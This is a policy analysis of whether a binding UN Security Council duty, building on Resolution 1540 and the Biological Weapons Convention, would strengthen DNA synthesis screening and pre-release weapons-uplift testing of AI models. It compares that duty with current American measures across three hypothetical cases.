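If CAISI publicly warned that a particular downloadable model was unusually helpful for making weapons, it would alert attackers as well as defenders. Officials might do better to warn the developer, allied governments and DNA suppliers privately. But then the public could not judge whether officials had responded adequately, and other developers would learn less from the case.

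No American rule requires the developer to act on a warning, since the framework under Order 14409 leaves out open-weight models. The EU has more formal authority. Its AI Act requires developers who offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, even if the company is based elsewhere or the weights are open. Fines may influence a company that wants European business, but they would have little effect on one with no assets or customers there, and they would not remove existing copies of its models.

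Once such a model is in circulation, governments have to rely on defenses outside it. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats prevention as one part of a strategy that also includes detecting outbreaks, identifying those responsible, responding and recovering. DNA screening remains one of the preventive measures, but Monrad and colleagues warn that many current screening protocols may be inadequate against more capable AI agents without further updates. Suppliers that no rule covers have no obligation to make those updates.

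## What would a binding international duty add?

A binding duty would apply to suppliers and developers that American rules do not cover, but only through their own governments. Resolution 1540 and the Biological Weapons Convention already impose such duties for biological weapons. Neither mentions AI, and both rely on states to pass the necessary laws and report honestly on them. Their record is the best available guide to what a new duty would achieve.

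### The record of Resolution 1540

In November 2025, the chair of the 1540 Committee (2025), the Security Council body that monitors the resolution, said that 185 of the UN's 193 members had reported on their measures. The other eight were more than twenty years late, since the Council had asked for first reports by October 2004.

A report is weak evidence of effective controls because it may describe laws that a government only plans to pass, and it can go out of date. Liberia last sent one in 2013, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have passed export-control laws, although Resolution 1540 has required every state to have export controls since 2004.

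The Committee also keeps a table of each state's measures against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It began updating these tables in 2026 for a review of the whole resolution, due by December 2027. Until the update is finished, any global count of biological controls will be somewhat out of date. Screening of DNA synthesis is a clear gap. Zakaria and colleagues found that many regions have neither a screening mandate nor the means to carry one out.

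The Committee can collect reports, train officials, put states that need help in touch with donors, and publish voluntary guides. It cannot inspect a laboratory, order a government to change its laws, or punish anyone. Its members are the fifteen states on the Council, and they must approve its experts under a procedure that lets any one member object. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing from an organization that follows the Council, found three of the nine expert posts vacant in March 2026. The Committee also had no chair at the time, because Council members were still arguing over who would lead the Council's committees.

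These disputes affect ordinary business such as the annual program of work, which members failed to agree on in 2025 after six revisions of the draft. The 2026 program passed with minor changes. Laura Navalta, the British diplomat who worked on it, told UNODA that areas likely to cause disagreement had been deliberately left out of the draft.

Russia wants the Committee to direct the experts strictly, while the United States wants them to have more freedom. In November 2025, American officials complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. The administration is therefore asking for a more active UN body on weapons proliferation, even though it rejects UN governance of AI.

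The Council last renewed the Committee's mandate in November 2022, for ten years, but the obligations on states have no end date.

The resolution has had some success. India, which objected in 2004 that the Council was assuming legislative powers, now runs an annual training program on the resolution with UNODA. In February 2026 the program taught officials from nine Asian and African countries. Two months later, more than 40 officials and other participants from nearly 20 Costa Rican ministries and institutions met at a German-funded workshop to work on a national plan for carrying out the resolution. Some of this might have happened without a binding duty, but the duty gives ministries in a small country a reason to meet and gives donors a reason to fund the work.

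### Why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no verification

The Convention's parties came closest to a verification system in 2001. After more than six years of talks, they had a draft protocol that would have required states to declare certain facilities and accept visits. President George W. Bush's administration rejected it that July, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

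The deadlock lasted until a review conference in 2022. That conference set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification, according to CBW Events (2026), a service that reports on the Convention's meetings. The group's December session ended without the final report it was supposed to adopt (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). The next session, in February 2026, made only modest progress (CBW Events, *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections*, 2026).

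By August 2026, the group was closer to agreement. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that 93.5% of the draft was highlighted in either green, which marks agreed text, or yellow. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, praised the progress but warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The group's last five working days before its mandate expires are 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*.

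Even if states agreed to the entire draft, it would not provide for inspectors. It would create two new mechanisms, one to review developments in science and technology and one to support cooperation and assistance. Its paragraphs on verification only list topics that later discussions might cover.

Some delegates have begun to ask whether another forum would work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice because it could support investigations of alleged attacks. But the Protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would do less to prevent someone from making one.

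### Trump's promise of AI verification

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by developing "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised specialists because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades.

Reactions to the proposal varied. NTI welcomed a head of state's interest in the subject and pointed to its own work using machine learning to detect nuclear proliferation. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a commentary on The Trench, a specialist website about chemical and biological weapons, found little substance in the proposal. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) argued that the Convention's parties should spend less time analyzing the details and more time using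 the political opening.

AI could plausibly help by comparing a state's declarations with its scientific publications, trade records and satellite images, then flagging inconsistencies for people to examine. It would help less with the hardest problem in biological verification, which is that the same equipment and organisms can serve a vaccine program or a weapons program. Inspectors would still have to visit the site and ask questions, and the Convention has none. China and Russia would also have good reason to doubt a system that only Americans controlled, so a system that "everyone can trust" would need data and software that both governments could examine.

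The promise seems to have had little effect on the negotiations. In Guthrie's account of the last day of the August 2026 session, the United States appears only once, when it joined Iran in asking for more time to consider a proposal on confidence-building measures.

This kind of verification would also mainly catch governments, since it starts from what states declare and looks for hidden state programs. Someone working alone with a chatbot and a small laboratory would leave few traces in national declarations. Article IV of the Convention, which requires states to prevent biological weapons work on their territory, and Resolution 1540 are more relevant to that threat.

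### Does Resolution 1540 already cover synthesis and AI?

Resolution 1540 probably already requires states to control some synthetic DNA, but not to screen every order.

1. The Convention covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so a pathogen made from synthetic DNA counts. *The Biological Weapons Convention and Security Council Resolution 1540*, a section of *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, concludes that states should update their laws on the use, transfer and export of dangerous agents accordingly.
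2. The "related materials" that Resolution 1540 requires states to control include items covered by multilateral arrangements, and the Australia Group's lists cover genetic material from certain dangerous organisms.
3. Paragraph 3 of the UN Security Council text requires effective measures to account for and secure these items "in production, use, storage or transport". A supplier that makes listed genetic material is producing such an item.

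A supplier cannot control listed material unless someone checks the ordered sequences for it. On this reading, a state that lets its suppliers ship the genes of listed pathogens to anyone without any check is already in breach.

The duty is still much narrower than a screening law. The resolution requires "appropriate" controls but lets each state choose them, so a government could argue that its pathogen licenses are enough. States outside the Australia Group could also dispute whether its lists apply to them. The duty would not clearly cover short fragments, AI-designed sequences that match no list, or identity checks on customers who order harmless DNA. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, an analysis from July 2026, confirms that no binding global standard requires all suppliers to apply the same sequence and customer checks.

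The resolution covers less of what AI developers do. Paragraph 2 requires laws against helping anyone who tries to make a biological weapon, which would apply to a developer that knowingly helped a terrorist. But criminal laws on assistance usually require knowledge or intent, so they would rarely apply to a company that releases a general-purpose model without intending it to be misused.

Paragraph 3 might cover AI models, because the definition of related materials includes "technology". Export-control lists generally use that word for specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, and they exempt information in the public domain. Open-weight models would probably be exempt for that reason. A government could put closed models on its own control list, as the Biden administration's short-lived export rule would have done, but one country's list probably would not create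 duties for others.

### Are the American measures a way of carrying out Resolution 1540?

American measures already carry out at least part of UN Security Council Resolution 1540. US criminal law forbids private biological weapons work, as paragraph 2 requires, and the Federal Select Agent Program and export licensing provide controls of the kind paragraph 3 requires. The 2026 screening policy adds a control for buyers with federal life-science funding. A condition on grants can count because the resolution requires states to adopt effective measures through their own procedures.

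Domestic rules and a binding international duty complement each other. Resolution 1540 has no inspectors, courts or police of its own, so it has no effect in a country that passes no laws to implement it. Without an international duty, a government may repeal even an excellent domestic rule at any time and owes other states no explanation.

A future US president could cancel the 2026 DNA screening policy without clearly breaching Resolution 1540, because the select agent rules and export controls would remain in place. If a new international duty specifically required screening, the United States would have to replace the policy with something equivalent or break international law.

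The Security Council could create such a duty without a new treaty. In paragraph 11 of Resolution 1540, it said it intended to take any further decisions the subject might require. A new resolution would need nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member.

### Arguments for a new duty

Most of the specialists whose work supports a new duty have argued for national laws or common standards rather than a Security Council resolution, but their reasons also apply to a resolution.

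*Strengthening global biosecurity* makes the case for a common minimum. How carefully a DNA order is checked may now depend less on the danger of the sequence than on which company receives it and in which country. A binding rule would give every supplier the same basic duties. The usual objection is that a text acceptable to all the permanent members of the Security Council would be vague. Resolution 1540 partly supports this objection, because it never defines "appropriate effective" measures. But even a vague duty to screen would be clearer than the present one, and governments could use the international standard ISO 20688-2 to fill in the details.

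A duty on every state would also leave attackers with fewer suppliers that do not screen orders. In the Institute for Progress model described earlier, protection improves quickly only when more than half of suppliers screen, which the American funding condition may not achieve by itself. Zakaria and colleagues write that many suppliers in poorer countries have no mandate because their governments have not yet considered the problem, not because anyone opposes screening. A binding duty would put the problem on those governments' agendas. It would not guarantee good laws, as the slow spread of export controls under Resolution 1540 shows, and governments may not enforce the laws they pass.

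The clearest advantage of a binding duty is permanence. A president can revise the American policy, as NTI points out, and Congress can repeal a statute, but neither can release the United States from a Security Council decision. That would take another Council vote, which any permanent member could veto. The veto would also make a badly written duty hard to correct. A government could still ignore the rule, but it would have to defend a breach, which is harder than announcing a new policy.

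The duty would also give rich states a basis for offering help and applying pressure. According to UNODA, several Council members say that uneven capacity and limited access to technical help still hold back Resolution 1540, particularly in developing countries. Its paragraph 7 invites states to offer assistance, and governments such as Japan, Germany and India do so. But a lack of money weakens this argument. UNODA says funding is increasingly constrained and competitive, and Navalta attributes some delays to UN staff cuts. Donors could pay for DNA screening without a new resolution, and if they didn't fund it under a new one, poorer states would have a duty they could not carry out.

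American market rules may spread screening without a treaty, as Hopkins and Mehta argue. But those rules cannot reach a supplier that has no American customers, and a binding duty would address that supplier's government.

### Objections and how supporters can answer them

The Trump administration opposes international AI rules in general, arguing that they burden innovation and cannot keep up with it. Technical change is a serious problem for a DNA-screening rule. If the Council had adopted a resolution in 2010 that fixed the screening threshold at 200 nucleotides, the resolution would now be out of date, and the Council would need to vote again to lower the threshold.

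National governments have also been slow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) notes that the United States took two decades to introduce basic oversight of gene synthesis. The paper describes a cycle in which officials wait for something to go wrong, choose the nearest available solution, and give the job to whichever agency is convenient. S. 3741 also attributes quickly outdated rules to "slow policymaking" across many agencies.

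A better Council resolution would require states to screen, but would leave the technical details (the threshold, the list of sequences and the test methods) to national regulators or a standards body. The Committee would be a poor place to update these details, because its members could not agree on a calendar of activities in 2025. This division is harder for AI, because standards bodies do not yet have a settled way of measuring uplift that a resolution could cite.

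Weak enforcement is the objection with the most evidence, including the Committee's record. Supporters can reply that national regulators and courts would do most of the enforcement. This reply works for states with capable regulators, but those states need the duty least. For other states, supporters can reasonably claim only that a weak duty plus technical help is likely to produce more screening than no duty.

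A veto could block a new resolution. In September 2025, Russia questioned whether AI in general belongs on the Council's agenda, and it already disagrees with the United States about the 1540 experts. Other members have shown limited interest. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a joint statement on AI and international security that Slovenia initiated on 31 December 2025. Of the other fourteen members, only France, Denmark and Greece supported it. The statement recognized AI's risks and benefits but is not binding.

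The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously, and all five permanent members have reason to fear a terrorist with a biological weapon. They can also veto any text they dislike. Agreement on a narrow duty covering DNA orders is therefore more plausible than agreement on one covering AI models, in which the United States and China each have large commercial interests.

In 2001, Bush's negotiators objected that declarations and visits could expose a pharmaceutical company's methods or a defense laboratory's work. A duty modeled on Resolution 1540 would require no such declarations or visits. States would report their laws and perhaps how many audits they had carried out, while customer records and lists of suspicious orders would stay with national authorities.

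Model test results are more sensitive, because an attacker could learn from a detailed result where a model is most useful. The duty could require a government to confirm that a developer has tested a model and acted on the result, without sending the result abroad. Other states would then have to take that government's word, so a new resolution would have to favor either secrecy or verification.

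The administration also worries about restraints on American companies. For DNA suppliers, this argument is weak because a worldwide rule would impose on foreign competitors the screening costs that the largest American suppliers already bear. The title of the Washington Examiner article describes universal screening as protection for American biotech. The Federation of American Scientists' paper also raises concerns about cheap Chinese synthesis providers, but over intellectual property.

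The argument is stronger for AI. American developers now test their models with the government by agreement, and a binding duty would take away their right to decline. Unequal enforcement might hurt them more than the duty itself. An American company that broke the rule could face lawsuits, leaks and hostile journalists, while a rival under a less demanding government might face no consequences. A common rule would remove this disadvantage only if other states applied it, and outsiders would need some way to check whether they did.

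### Three cases

The comparison below assumes a hypothetical new Chapter VII resolution with two main obligations. States would have to require every DNA supplier on their territory to screen all orders and customers. They would also have to require developers to test how much their most capable models help with weapons before releasing them, and to withhold or safeguard any model that exceeded a set limit. A committee like the present one would collect reports. A real resolution would probably be weaker.

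| Case and rule | Covered? | Legally required? | Does anyone check? | Survives a change of government? | Reaches actors abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privately funded American buyer, American measures | Only if the supplier screens everyone | No | NIST tests listed suppliers | No | Little, if the buyer orders from a foreign company |
| Same buyer, new duty | Yes, through the supplier | Yes, once Congress passes a law | American regulators | Yes | Yes, if the foreign company's government complies |
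| Supplier in a state without screening rules, American measures | Only if it wants customers with US federal funding | No | NIST, if the supplier seeks listing | No | Partly, through the American market |
| Same supplier, new duty | Yes | Yes, once its own government passes a law | Probably poorly | Yes | Yes, in law |
| Open-weight model released abroad, American measures | No | No | CAISI can test it after release | Uncertain | Only through warnings and persuasion |
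| Same model, new duty | Yes, before release | Yes, once the developer's government passes a law | Its government before release, anyone after | Yes | Yes, but not copies already downloaded |

A new international duty would not directly bind a privately funded American company that places an order. American courts generally do not enforce Security Council decisions against private parties without legislation, so Congress would still have to pass a bill like S. 3741. A UN resolution would then add little, because the law would require the company's American supplier to screen the order with or without it.

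Before that vote, the duty would give Congress an international obligation to meet, and the United States would be in breach if Congress did nothing. Afterward, it would make repeal harder. The duty would also cover the American company's orders from a foreign supplier and make the supplier's own government responsible for enforcement. S. 3741 would already cover those orders because it applies to companies that sell into the United States, so in this buyer's case Congress could get most of the benefit without waiting for the Council.

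The American measures affect a supplier in a country without screening rules only if it wants customers with US federal funding. A binding international duty would require its government to regulate it wherever its customers are.

This is where a binding duty would add the most, especially if Zakaria and colleagues are right that inattention is often the obstacle. It would also be slow to implement. Costa Rica held its first workshop on a national plan for Resolution 1540 in August 2025 and was still developing the plan eight months later, even though it had strong institutions, foreign money and UN help. States with fewer officials could take much longer, and DNA design tools will keep improving while they draft their laws.

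A law also would not show that the supplier's software works. The present Committee could record that the law existed, but it could not test the screening. A resolution could partly solve this by requiring suppliers to test their software on a common benchmark, such as the one that NIST plans to have international organizations administer. A small supplier could then use free software, take the test and send its regulator the score. This would cost far less than building an inspectorate.

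Once an open-weight model has been released abroad, American officials can do little beyond testing it and warning people. A binding international duty would apply before the release, while a government can still prevent it.

The effect of a binding duty would depend heavily on China, whose companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. China could veto the resolution, so the duty would exist only if China accepted it. China would then have to order its companies to delay or withhold valuable products based on a limit that scientists do not yet know how to set. Two governments could test the same model and reach different conclusions in good faith.

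Open-weight models make enforcement easier in one way, because once the developer publishes a model, other governments can download and test it without inspectors or permission. Few other arms-control obligations are as easy to check from outside. If several institutes found that a model far exceeded the agreed limit, the developer's government would have to explain why its own tests had missed this or why it had allowed the release. It would be too late to recall the copies, but other states could use the findings to demand proper testing of the next model.
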